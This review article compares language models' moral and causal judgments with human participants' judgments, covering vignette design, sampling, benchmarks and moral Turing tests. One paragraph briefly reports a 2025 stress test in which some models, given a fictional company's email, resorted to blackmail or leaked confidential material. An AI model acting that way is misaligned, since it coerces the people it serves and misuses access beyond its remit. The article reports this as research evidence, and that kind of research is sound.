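# Comparing large language models' moral and causal judgments with those of human participants

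## What is being compared, and why

Psychologists study moral and causal judgment by giving people short written stories and asking who caused an outcome, who is to blame for it, or whether an act was wrong. Since about 2020, researchers have also given such stories to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and measured how closely the models' answers match those of human participants. Although people and models receive the same text and question, a match or mismatch is hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on how the stories work, how a model produces its answer, and what the researcher wanted to know.

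### The vignette experiment

A vignette is a short written scenario followed by a question about it. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives this example. A merry-go-round horse can hold only one child, and Suzy is sitting on it. Billy climbs on too, although the rules forbid it, and the horse breaks under their weight. Did Billy cause the horse to break?

People tend to answer yes. This is a little odd as physics, since Suzy's weight also helped break the horse. The usual explanation is that people often pick the event that violated a norm as the cause. One story cannot establish this, because readers might name Billy because he arrived second, or because he moved while Suzy sat still. So the experimenter writes another version, identical except that Billy has permission to climb on, and randomly assigns each reader to one version. Suppose that 80 of 100 readers answer yes when Billy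 breaks the rule, and 50 of 100 when he has permission (the figures are invented). Billy arrives second and moves in both versions, so the 30-point difference must come from the rule, unless it is due to chance.

A factor is a feature that researchers vary on purpose, and its possible values are called attributes. Here the factor is Billy's standing under the rules, and its attributes are "forbidden" and "permitted". Real experiments often vary several factors at once, but researchers still measure each factor's effect by asking the same question and comparing the average answers across its attributes.

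Because the experiment consists of text, a researcher can give it to a language model almost unchanged. The researcher can then compare the model with people on its answer to each version and on how much its answer changes between versions. Two models can be equally close to people on the first measure and differ on the second. A model that answers yes 65% of the time to both versions of the merry-go-round story would be 15 points from the human figure on each, and the rule would have no effect on its answers. A model that answers yes 95% of the time when Billy breaks the rule and 65% when he has permission would also be 15 points off on each version, but its 30-point difference between versions would match the human difference exactly.

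### Four kinds of judgment

Researchers put several different questions to such stories, and the answers are not interchangeable.

| Judgment | Definition | Question about the story |
|---|---|---|
| Causal judgment | Whether, or how far, a person or event caused an outcome | Did Billy cause the horse to break? |
| Wrongness | How bad an act is | How wrong was it for Billy to climb on? |
| Permissibility | Whether someone may do the act | Was it morally permissible for Billy to climb on? |
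| Blame | How far a person is at fault for what happened | How much blame does Billy deserve for the broken horse? |

Small changes to the story can alter some of these judgments and not others. If the horse had held, climbing on would have been about as wrong, but there would be no breakage to blame anyone for. If Billy had no way of knowing the rule, his weight would still have helped to break the horse, but most readers would presumably blame him less. In the original story, Suzy contributed to the outcome but did nothing wrong.

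Wrongness and permissibility are more closely related, but wrongness comes in degrees, while permissibility is usually a matter of yes or no. A lie and a murder may both be impermissible, but the murder is far worse. Permissibility is also distinct from causation. In the trolley problem, a standard dilemma in moral philosophy, someone diverts a runaway trolley away from several people and towards one. Philosophers agree that the diversion causes that person's death but disagree about whether it is permissible.

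The judgments are related but distinct. Nie and colleagues note that theorists have based formal models of blame on models of how people select causes. But a language model that matches people's ratings of wrongness may still distribute blame quite differently.

None of the four questions has an established correct answer, so Nie and colleagues report "agreement" rather than "accuracy". They did not want to imply that a closer match to people is necessarily better. Agreement here means any measured match between model and human answers, even if the human answers are mistaken.

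### How a language model produces an answer

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks an end marker. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling an enormous die on which likelier words occupy more sides.

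Suppose the merry-go-round story ends with a request to answer yes or no, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. If the researcher can see these probabilities, they can rescale the first two to add up to one, which gives 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no. Many commercial models do not provide them, in which case the researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers (repeated sampling).

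The number of yeses in a model's repeated answers depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much the model's choice of words varies. The software in effect raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If yes has a probability of 0.8 and no has 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and roughly 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of yes approaches one. The spread in the answers therefore depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chose, so 80 yeses in 100 samples from a model can't be interpreted in the same way as 80 yeses from 100 people.

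After its first training, a language model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with suitable replies (instruction tuning), and commonly also on people's ratings of its replies. This matters for moral questions in particular, because a chatbot's answer about Billy may reflect both what people have written about children and rules and what the raters and the company preferred. In *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, a review of how cognitive scientists use these models, Ong (2024) warns that a company's safeguards might restrict a model's moral judgments to one particular view, and that outsiders cannot tell which behaviour comes from the data and which from engineering. Many recent models also generate reasoning before they answer, so the probability of "Yes" depends on the particular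 reasoning they generated.

### Two purposes

Researchers run these studies partly to learn how a model will judge when it advises people or acts for them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague receives a moral judgment even if the developer didn't intend to supply one. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make the same point about systems in health care and finance in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on models that act through software tools. Researchers with this aim study the model and use the human answers as a reference point.

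The other reason is to learn whether models can stand in for participants in research, as instruments for studying people. Schröder and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a prompt contains a description of the person to simulate, then the vignette, then the questionnaire. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. According to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives*, one piece of exploratory research cost $2,125 with models, against an estimated $375,000 with people. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, proposed a "Turing Experiment", in which a model has to simulate a representative sample of participants, unlike the classic Turing test, which involves a single individual.

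Ong observes that a single experiment can support either kind of inference. He adds that the model can also serve as a theory of how people learn. If a model trained only on text gives norm-breakers a special causal role, then text alone is enough to learn to do so. If the model failed to do this, the result would show much less, because a later model might succeed.

Problems arise when a result obtained to learn about a model is used to learn about people, or the reverse. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) considers both purposes, and two of the mismatches it reports illustrate the problem. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. These findings were useful to anyone who wanted to know what moral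 advice GPT-3.5 would give. But a researcher using the model in place of participants would have drawn two false conclusions about people, and could not have detected the errors without asking people.

A user who asks for advice gets one answer and may be reassured that it is near the middle of human opinion, but research on people usually needs to capture their disagreement as well. Dillion and colleagues concede that any one model can act as only a single participant, because training on many people's writing tends to collapse their judgments into one typical opinion. Ong notes more generally that a researcher may treat a model's outputs as samples of individual people or as a summary of the population, and that treating a summary as a set of individuals will bias the conclusions.

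New stories pose no special problem when researchers want the model's own judgment, but when the model stands in for human participants, its answer to a new story is a guess about how people would respond. Schröder and colleagues report an objection that follows from this: if researchers must check every simulation against human data, they might as well have collected the human data to begin with. The objection is strongest against replacing participants outright and weaker against piloting, where a researcher tries out draft questions on a model and then runs the real study with people. Piloting is among the uses Dillion and colleagues recommend.

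A model that convincingly plays a retired farmer shows how it predicts retired farmers would answer, but it may give quite different answers when a user asks for its advice. Its verdicts on vignettes also don't settle how it will act. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes a 2025 stress test in which experimenters gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email and then put the models' goals in conflict. Some of the models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material, although the textbook reports that they scored well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment. A study of vignettes is therefore decent evidence about the advice a model gives on similar questions, but weak evidence about its conduct.

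### From crowd labels to direct comparison

The early work used benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a label for each. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, wrote most of the scenarios, often in pairs that differ by a few words. Other workers labelled them again, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. They also kept divisive topics such as mercy killing out of the main set. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. After training on ETHICS examples, ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model they tested, averaged 71% on the standard test and 48% on a harder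 one. GPT-3, with only a few examples in its prompt, scored 39% and 32%. Guessing would score 24%. These models are long obsolete, but the benchmark's design has lasted, and so has its limitation, which is that a set built from cases on which nearly everyone agrees cannot show how a model handles contested ones.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi to predict moral verdicts on short descriptions, using 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments from existing datasets, including ETHICS. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the label 92.8% of the time and GPT-3 60.2%. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025),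 added GPT-4, which reached 79.5%. Part of Delphi's lead probably reflects practice with the dataset's own labels, since GPT-3 reached 82.8% with a handful of examples in its prompt, more than GPT-4 did without any.

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries online. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors found it easy to elicit racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts, and the site acquired a disclaimer within days. van Duijn and colleagues explained a deeper problem by distinguishing descriptive morality, what people judge right, from prescriptive morality, what they ought to do. Delphi's data recorded the judgments of a particular group, but it was presented in a way that encouraged the public to treat it as a source of moral judgment. The 2025 version is more careful, describing a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants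 and stating that the labels came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers.

In 2023 researchers began to compare general-purpose models directly with participants in psychological experiments. Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and average human ratings, while Nie and colleagues found that models and people weighted the features of a story quite differently. Others soon objected to replacing participants with models. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues replied to Dillion's group in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024) that human subjects are "in various ways indispensable".

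The dispute sharpened in 2025 with Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further trained on about ten million human responses from 160 experiments. Its developers claimed it could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words. Schröder and colleagues responded by rewording moral scenarios, which shifted human ratings much more than those of the four models they tested, including Centaur. All four are well behind the strongest models of 2026, so the result may not hold for current ones. Some objections apply however good the model is. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists *interpreting alignment as explanation* as an error, and even a perfect match would not explain why people answer as they do. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues wrote that models reproduce the aggregate human response to classic dilemmas but tend to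 be more rigid than people, and that no single benchmark score captures their moral judgment.

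## Deciding what would count as alignment

A model could match human moral judgment by siding with the majority, by ranking acts in the same order of wrongness, or by giving answers that vary as much as people's do. It can do one of these and fail at the others. Before collecting data, researchers therefore have to decide which kind of match they are testing, because the choice determines which stories they need, which question to ask and how many participants to recruit.

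### Five kinds of match

Suppose that most people call three acts wrong, and that they also rate how wrong each one is from 0 to 100. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch averages 40, reading a partner's messages 60, and stealing from a colleague's wallet 90. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

A model that calls all three acts wrong agrees with the majority human verdict on each. It might still rate the broken promise at 90 and the theft at 40, reversing the human ranking. Another model might rate the acts at 70, 80 and 95, which matches the human ranking but puts the broken promise 30 points above the human rating.

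Suppose the lunch story has two versions. In one, the friend waits alone for an hour, and people rate the broken promise at 45 on average. In the other, the promiser phones ahead, and the average is 35. A model that answers 40 to both is within five points of the human average each time, but its answers don't change with the phone call. A model that always answers 45 and 35 reproduces the effect of the call exactly, but not the spread of individual people's ratings, which run from 0 to 90.

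| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Same majority verdict | A choice question about each story, and enough people to establish which side the majority is on (near-even splits need the most) |
| Same ranking of acts | Ratings of many acts, from trivial to grave, on the same question |
| Same level of rating | The same numerical scale for people and model, and the distance between them on each story |
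| Same response to each feature | Versions of a story that differ in one feature, random assignment of readers to versions, and a comparison of the resulting differences |
| Same spread of answers | The answers of individual people, and either the model's probabilities or many repeated answers |

The five claims do not run in strict order from weakest to strongest. A model can respond to every feature as people do and still rate everything 20 points too high. If its average ratings exactly equalled people's on every version of every story, its responses to features would have to match too. A model can meet the standard for averages but not the one for features only because researchers accept approximate matches. Only a model that gives each answer as often as people do, on every version, is certain to meet the other four standards for that question.

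Published results often support a narrower claim than readers take from them. The correlation of 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 is mainly evidence about ranking, since adding 20 points to each of the model's ratings would leave it unchanged. People and models can also reach similar verdicts while responding differently to a feature of the dilemma. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) found that both tended to reject harming someone for the greater good in difficult dilemmas, but personal framing affected the models more.

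### Whether people should be the standard

All five claims use human answers as the target, and Nie and colleagues chose the word "agreement" to avoid treating those answers as correct. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue for the same caution more fully in *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey of research on the moral competence of language models. They argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity. To get a single label from a divided group, a researcher has to aggregate its judgments. Different methods give different labels, and there is no neutral way to choose among them.

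Aggregated judgments can also be inconsistent. Suppose three readers judge whether a nurse was at fault for an injury, and all agree that she was at fault if and only if she knew of the risk and could have prevented the harm. One reader thinks she knew and could have prevented it, another that she knew but could not have prevented it, and the third that she could have prevented it but did not know. Majorities say that she knew and that she could have prevented the harm, but only one reader finds her at fault. A model trained to match the majority on each question would therefore give inconsistent answers. Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases, where they accept that there may be a correct answer.

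A designer may sometimes want a model to differ from people. Suppose people are readier to excuse a harmful act when they benefit from it. A model used in place of human participants should reproduce that leniency to predict their judgments accurately. The developer of an advice chatbot might want to remove that leniency, because a chatbot with the same bias will help users justify what they already wanted to do.

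Agreement can also conceal a shared bias. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, found that people and language models both have a blame bias against driverless cars. This shared bias would raise an agreement score whether or not the harsher judgment is justified. But a departure from human judgment isn't necessarily an improvement. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models also tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" to logically identical moral questions, a departure that seems undesirable.

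### Matching verdicts and moral competence

A more basic objection is that matching people's verdicts, however closely, does not show that a model can reason about morality. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw an analogy with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so predicting them would not make it competent at mathematics. They also cite Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022), who found that models could outscore people on ethics datasets and still change their verdicts when someone reworded a case without altering its moral content.

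The objection has little force against a study that aims to predict participants' judgments, because it must predict their mistakes too. The analogy is also imperfect, because moral philosophers commonly test theories against people's considered judgments about cases, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without polling anyone. Those considered judgments are therefore at least some evidence about which theories are right. In clear cases, matching people's judgments is also a reasonable minimum requirement, since a model that approved of armed robbery would fail any plausible test of competence.

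The objection is serious, however, for a model that gives advice or acts on its own, because it will encounter cases that no one has tested. A philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere made this argument in *Nature* in 2026, according to the university. They wrote that showing moral competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

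Snoswell and colleagues examined how far existing research tests for this kind of competence. They searched for papers from 2020 onwards that evaluated models empirically, then followed citations until they found no new papers, ending with 69. The searches ran from March to July 2025, so the survey largely misses the most recent work. They classified each paper by the cases it used (datasets), what it asked the model to do (behaviours) and how it scored the result (metrics). A paper could fall into several categories.

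| Dimension | Number of papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Fixed sets of cases 66; interactive scenarios 2; artificial dilemmas 37; staged everyday scenarios 24; cases from real life 14 |
| Behaviours | Giving verdicts 68; justifying them 33; weighing morally relevant features 23; adjusting to a different moral outlook on request 13; recognising when more information is needed 3 |
| Metrics | Comparison with reference answers 52; consistency 28; quality of reasoning 27; reasonableness of verdicts 10; moral Turing tests 7 |

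Their main complaint is that almost every paper gave the model a short story from which the writer had already removed nearly everything irrelevant. In their view, the writer has then done 99% of the task, and the model is tested only on the last 1%. The merry-go-round story, for instance, mentions the rule about one child per horse because it matters, whereas someone watching a real playground would have to notice the sign. They call the ability to pick out what matters "moral sensitivity", and found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information to pick from. None of the 69 papers checked whether a model's stated justification was the actual basis for its verdict.

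The survey proposes the standard of a reasonable agent in place of a correct answer. Such an agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This avoids having to pick one label for a contested case, but someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends, and the survey offers no procedure for doing so. It is also unclear how much work on this already exists, because the survey counts ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable but elsewhere describes the question as untouched.

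### Testing whether models notice what matters

Kilov and colleagues, a group that includes all three authors of the survey, tried to measure competence more directly. They divided it into five tasks:

1. Identify the morally relevant features of a situation.
2. Weigh their importance.
3. Give the reasons why they matter.
4. Combine the reasons into an overall judgment.
5. Say what further information would help.

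The researchers gave these tasks to six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. In the first experiment, the models responded to 12 vignettes from published datasets, and 22 lay people responded to three each. The researchers kept the best human response to each vignette. A separate group of 590 people compared responses in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

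The researchers used these choices to estimate a Bradley–Terry score for each language model, with the lay responses fixed at zero. Under this method, the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is A's score minus B's. A score of 0.33 therefore means winning about 58% of comparisons with the lay responses, and a score of −0.35 means winning about 41%.

On published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task. GPT-4o (0.33), o1 (0.24), DeepSeek V3 (0.17) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.14) did better at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude were also better at weighing features, and four models were better at identifying what further information was needed. Only GPT-4o did better at giving reasons, and only Llama 3.3 did better at reaching an overall judgment.

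The second experiment used 12 new scenarios based on unpublished stories. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and the scenarios now mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. They also added responses from professional philosophers, and 586 new raters compared the responses. This time three models did significantly worse than lay people at identifying relevant features: Claude (−0.35), Gemini (−0.21) and DeepSeek (−0.14). Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing them. No model differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was again better at asking for more information.

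Kilov and colleagues conclude that models reason well enough once someone has pointed out the relevant features, but are less good at finding those features themselves. By comparison, they note, people who come across an injured person in the street notice the injury at once and ignore the day of the week and the lighting. If they are right, ordinary vignettes overstate how well a model would do as an adviser, because users include irrelevant details when they describe their problems and sometimes omit relevant ones.

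The experiments don't quite establish that the irrelevant details caused the decline, because several things changed at once. The first set of stories may have been in the models' training data and the second set was new, so the models may have done worse because the stories were unfamiliar rather than because of the extra detail. The raters also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. A cleaner test would present the same new story with and without the irrelevant details. The decline was also uneven, since GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not fall significantly below the lay responses on any task.

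It is also somewhat unclear what the raters were measuring. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may have no advantage on everyday problems, or the raters may have been unable to recognise better reasoning. On average, 72% to 73% of raters sided with the majority on a comparison, but this figure would be a little over 60% even if groups of about ten raters chose at random. The researchers also did not equalise writing style, so some preferences may have been for the prose rather than the reasoning.

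### The case for a more favourable verdict

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that researchers have underestimated the models. Lazar also co-authored the survey and the experiments, so this is partly a reassessment from within the same group, though it addresses MoReBench, a benchmark that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each of the benchmark's 1,000 dilemmas has a rubric, written by philosophers, that lists the points a good analysis should contain. An automated judge checks a model's answer against each point. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%.

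Zhu and Lazar object that the philosophers and the models did different tasks. The philosophers listed everything that might matter, while the models wrote an essay, and a good essay leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics. On 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics covered 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics, while its essays covered 70.9%. GPT-5.4's coverage rose from 68.2% with essays to 88.0% with rubrics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 71.9% to 83.6%.

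Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' rubric. The models had more unique points even though Zhu and Lazar had chosen dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to contain the most. However, nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting both sides fairly, and they grant that some of these may not count as moral considerations.

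Under MoReBench's instructions, rubrics should list points that most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the human-written points too specific. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these points and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a good reply to MoReBench, though the high scores of small models perhaps weaken it. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the human content with its rubrics. On the rewritten benchmark, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 89.9. Either small models are nearly as good as the best ones at this kind of moral analysis, or the revised test is too easy to tell them apart. Language models also did most of the rewriting and judging. No philosopher wrote essays for the same judge to score, so the original task still has no human benchmark.

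Zhu and Lazar's reanalysis answers Kilov and colleagues only in part. The newer models can clearly list relevant considerations when a dilemma is laid out for them, which fits the first experiment. But MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully prepared too, so the reanalysis does not test whether a model would notice the same considerations in a messy account. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge this, and add that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons. They also did not repeat the second experiment with newer models, so its results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

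### Being preferred by people

The moral Turing test asks human judges to compare a machine's moral answers with a person's. In the original version, the machine passes if the judges can't tell which answers are the machine's. In the comparative version, it passes if they rate its answers at least as highly as the person's. Passing either version is different from matching people's verdicts, because one answer can be much better argued than another that reaches the same verdict.

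Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They took ten scenarios from earlier research by Aharoni and others. Half were moral offences, such as armed robbery, and half were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates explained why each act was or was not wrong. For each scenario, the researchers paired GPT-4's first answer, limited to 600 characters, with the best student answer. They showed the ten pairs to a representative sample of US adults without mentioning that a computer had written half of the passages, and included 286 participants in the analysis.

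GPT-4 passed the comparative test because participants preferred its passages on seven of ten qualities, including fairness, trustworthiness and virtue. The gap was widest for intelligence, where the median participant chose GPT-4 three more times than the human writer across the ten pairs. Preferences did not differ significantly for compassion, emotionality or bias. GPT-4 failed the original test, however, because participants who were told that a computer had written one passage in each pair identified it better than chance on nine of the ten pairs, and 80% of them were right more than half the time.

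Readers preferred GPT-4's explanations to the best of those written by 68 students, and could usually tell the two apart. This is mostly good news for a developer of advice software, though Aharoni and colleagues worry that people may accept harmful advice because it sounds wise. It counts against using GPT-4 as a substitute for research participants, because it shows that GPT-4 does not write as those students do. GPT-4's verdicts might still match theirs, but the experiment did not test that.

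Style may also account for some of the preference. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students', and 70% of participants said they noticed a difference in length. As its title indicates, the published reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes the models' apparent superiority to style.

Garcia and colleagues also measured agreement. They collected human and GPT-3.5 responses to 60 scenarios and had 230 people guess the source of each response and say whether they agreed with it. The raters identified the source 64% to 71% of the time, depending on the comparison, and were less likely to agree with a response if they thought a machine had written it. An expanded version, *A moral Turing test* (2026), found detection rates consistently above chance but below 75%. Participants again agreed less with answers they thought came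 from a machine, regardless of who had actually written them, even though they favoured the machine's justifications in particularly hard moral scenarios.

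## Choosing the scenarios

Researchers need stories that suit the kind of match they want to test. They can take stories from psychology papers, pay crowdworkers to write them, generate them with a language model, write new ones themselves, or collect posts from advice forums. No source does well on control, realism and novelty all at once.

| Source | Control over features | Realism | Novelty to the model |
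|---|---|---|---|
| Published psychology vignettes | High | Low | Low, since the stories and human results are in print |
| Crowd-written stories | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low once the dataset is public |
| Advice-forum posts | Very low | High | Depends on the date of the post |
| Generated dilemmas | High in design, less so in practice | Moderate | High at first, though the plots may be familiar |
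| Newly written items | Up to the writer | Up to the writer | High until publication |

### Where the stories come from

For MoCa, Nie and colleagues transcribed 206 stories from 24 papers, 144 about causation and 62 about moral permissibility. Psychologists had written the stories to test particular features, so two experts could label the features in each one, and earlier experiments had shown how those features affect people's judgments. However, many of the moral stories are far from ordinary life. In one, the only way to save a building full of people is to kill a teenager who is about to set off a bomb.

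ETHICS, the large crowd-written dataset from 2020, has more ordinary situations. Nie and colleagues object that crowd-written stories are often careless and lack experimental control. The paired examples in ETHICS provide some control, but a writer who changes a few words to reverse the verdict may change several features at once. Researchers can still reuse such a dataset. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) collected new labels and reasons from people and models for 500 items derived from ETHICS. The models often chose the majority's label but justified it differently, for example by placing more or less emphasis on harm, promises or desert than people did.

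For realism, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) took its scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset uses posts from July to December 2024 and counts each direct reply as one judgment. The final set has 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 judgments each. The stories differ from one another in many ways, so nobody can tell which difference led readers to excuse one poster and condemn another. Commenters also choose which posts to answer and can read earlier replies, so their judgments are neither a random sample nor fully independent.

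Generated dilemmas are an attempt to combine control with scale. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses a template that varies three features: whether the harm was a means to the good outcome or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the details. Combining the features gives eight versions of each scenario, so 50 scenarios produced the 400 items of the OffTheRails benchmark. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. In some versions, the city has ordered construction there, so the residents would lose the park whatever she did.

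One hundred people rated 80 of the items. They rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable, but both effects were weak. They rated causing harm as no less permissible than failing to prevent it. Fränken and colleagues suggest that some readers assumed someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would make the "avoidable" harm seem unavoidable. Researchers who use generated stories therefore need to check that a feature affects people's judgments before testing whether it affects a model's.

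New scenarios also need their own human answers. In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o move existing causal stories into new settings, then labelled each new story with the original's answer. They inspected 310 of the 930 generated stories and found only two that lacked essential information. But the labels still depend on the assumption that people would judge each new story as they judged the original.

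Researchers who write their own scenarios can control the scenarios' features and the amount of irrelevant detail. Kilov and colleagues had an independent moral philosopher select their 12 new scenarios from a larger pool. The disadvantage is that new scenarios have no results from earlier experiments, so researchers must collect all the human judgments themselves, which is one reason such sets tend to be small.

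### Features that affect causal judgments

The examples below all concern gardeners and a plant that dies.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal structure | The plant dies only if both gardeners water it (conjunctive), or if either one does (disjunctive). |
| Statistical norm | A gardener who always waters at dawn waters at noon for once, and the plant dies. |
| Prescriptive norm | A gardener waters at noon although the owner has forbidden it, and the plant dies. |
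| Awareness | The gardener has, or has not, read the owner's notice. |
| Action or omission | A gardener pours weedkiller on the plant, or fails to water it. |
| Timing | One gardener waters in the morning and the other in the evening, and the plant dies overnight. |

Nie and colleagues cite the psychologists who studied each factor. Wells and Gavanski (1989) and Mandel (2003) examined causal structure, which determines whether an event was necessary for the outcome or merely sufficient. Knobe and Fraser (2008), among others, found that people tend to name the abnormal event as the cause. An event can violate a statistical norm by being unusual or a prescriptive norm by breaking a rule, a distinction that Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) discuss. Norms also apply to objects, since Sytsma (2021) reports that people are more likely to name a machine as the cause when it malfunctions.

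Samland and colleagues (2016) and Kominsky and Phillips (2019) studied awareness. People judge an agent more harshly for knowingly doing something with a foreseeable bad result than for doing it in ignorance. In MoCa, awareness means knowing that one's act breaks a norm or is abnormal, so a researcher cannot vary awareness in a story where nothing abnormal happens.

People also tend to select actions over omissions, which Ritov and Baron (1992) called omission bias. Reuter and colleagues (2014) found that people prefer later events, but Henne and colleagues (2021) found that people tend to select the earlier event when it determines what follows. A story about timing therefore has to specify both the order of the events and how they are connected.

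### Features that affect permissibility

The examples for permissibility use a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless a guard intervenes at the cost of one man's life.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Means or side effect | The guard uses the man's body to stop the trolley, or diverts it onto a track where he happens to be standing. |
| Personal force | She pushes him with her hands, or opens a trapdoor under him with a switch. |
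| Avoidability | He would have lived if she had done nothing, or would have died anyway. |
| Who benefits | She is one of the people she saves, or saves only others. |
| Instrument or patient of harm | She redirects the trolley, or moves the carriage in which the man is sitting into its path. |

People generally find harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, a distinction that Hauser (2006) and Christensen and colleagues (2014) examined. They are less willing to permit harm that involves personal force, which Greene and colleagues (2009) studied. They are more willing to permit harm that would have happened anyway, which Moore, Clark and Kane (2008) and Huebner, Hauser and Pettit (2011) studied. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) found that people usually prefer to intervene on the instrument of harm, here the trolley, rather than on its potential victims.

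Who benefits from an act may have opposite effects on answers to "Would you do it?" and "Was it permissible for her to do it?", even when the story is the same. Nie and colleagues cite Bloomfield (2007) for the claim that people are more likely to act when they benefit themselves, but add that people prefer others to be altruistic.

Classic dilemmas often change several factors at once. Pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path uses him as a means, requires personal force and acts on the victim rather than the trolley, whereas diverting the trolley with a switch does none of these. If a model and a group of people both rate the push as worse, their judgments may depend on different factors.

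### Whether the model already knows the story

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test scenario or the human results on it. Published vignettes are especially at risk because a psychology article typically contains the story, the average human answer and an explanation of that answer. Nie and colleagues put the MoCa stories online and submitted an earlier version to BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. A model could therefore match people on the merry-go-round story by recalling the published finding.

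Contamination matters most when researchers want to predict people's answers to new stories. Yet *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check for it and cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions with people's on novel scenarios.

The best measurements of data contamination in psychology concern questionnaires rather than vignettes. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality and values. When the researchers hid the most informative word of an item, GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time, while the average for all the models was 39%. When asked to produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by an average of 0.10 points per item, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by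 1.73 points.

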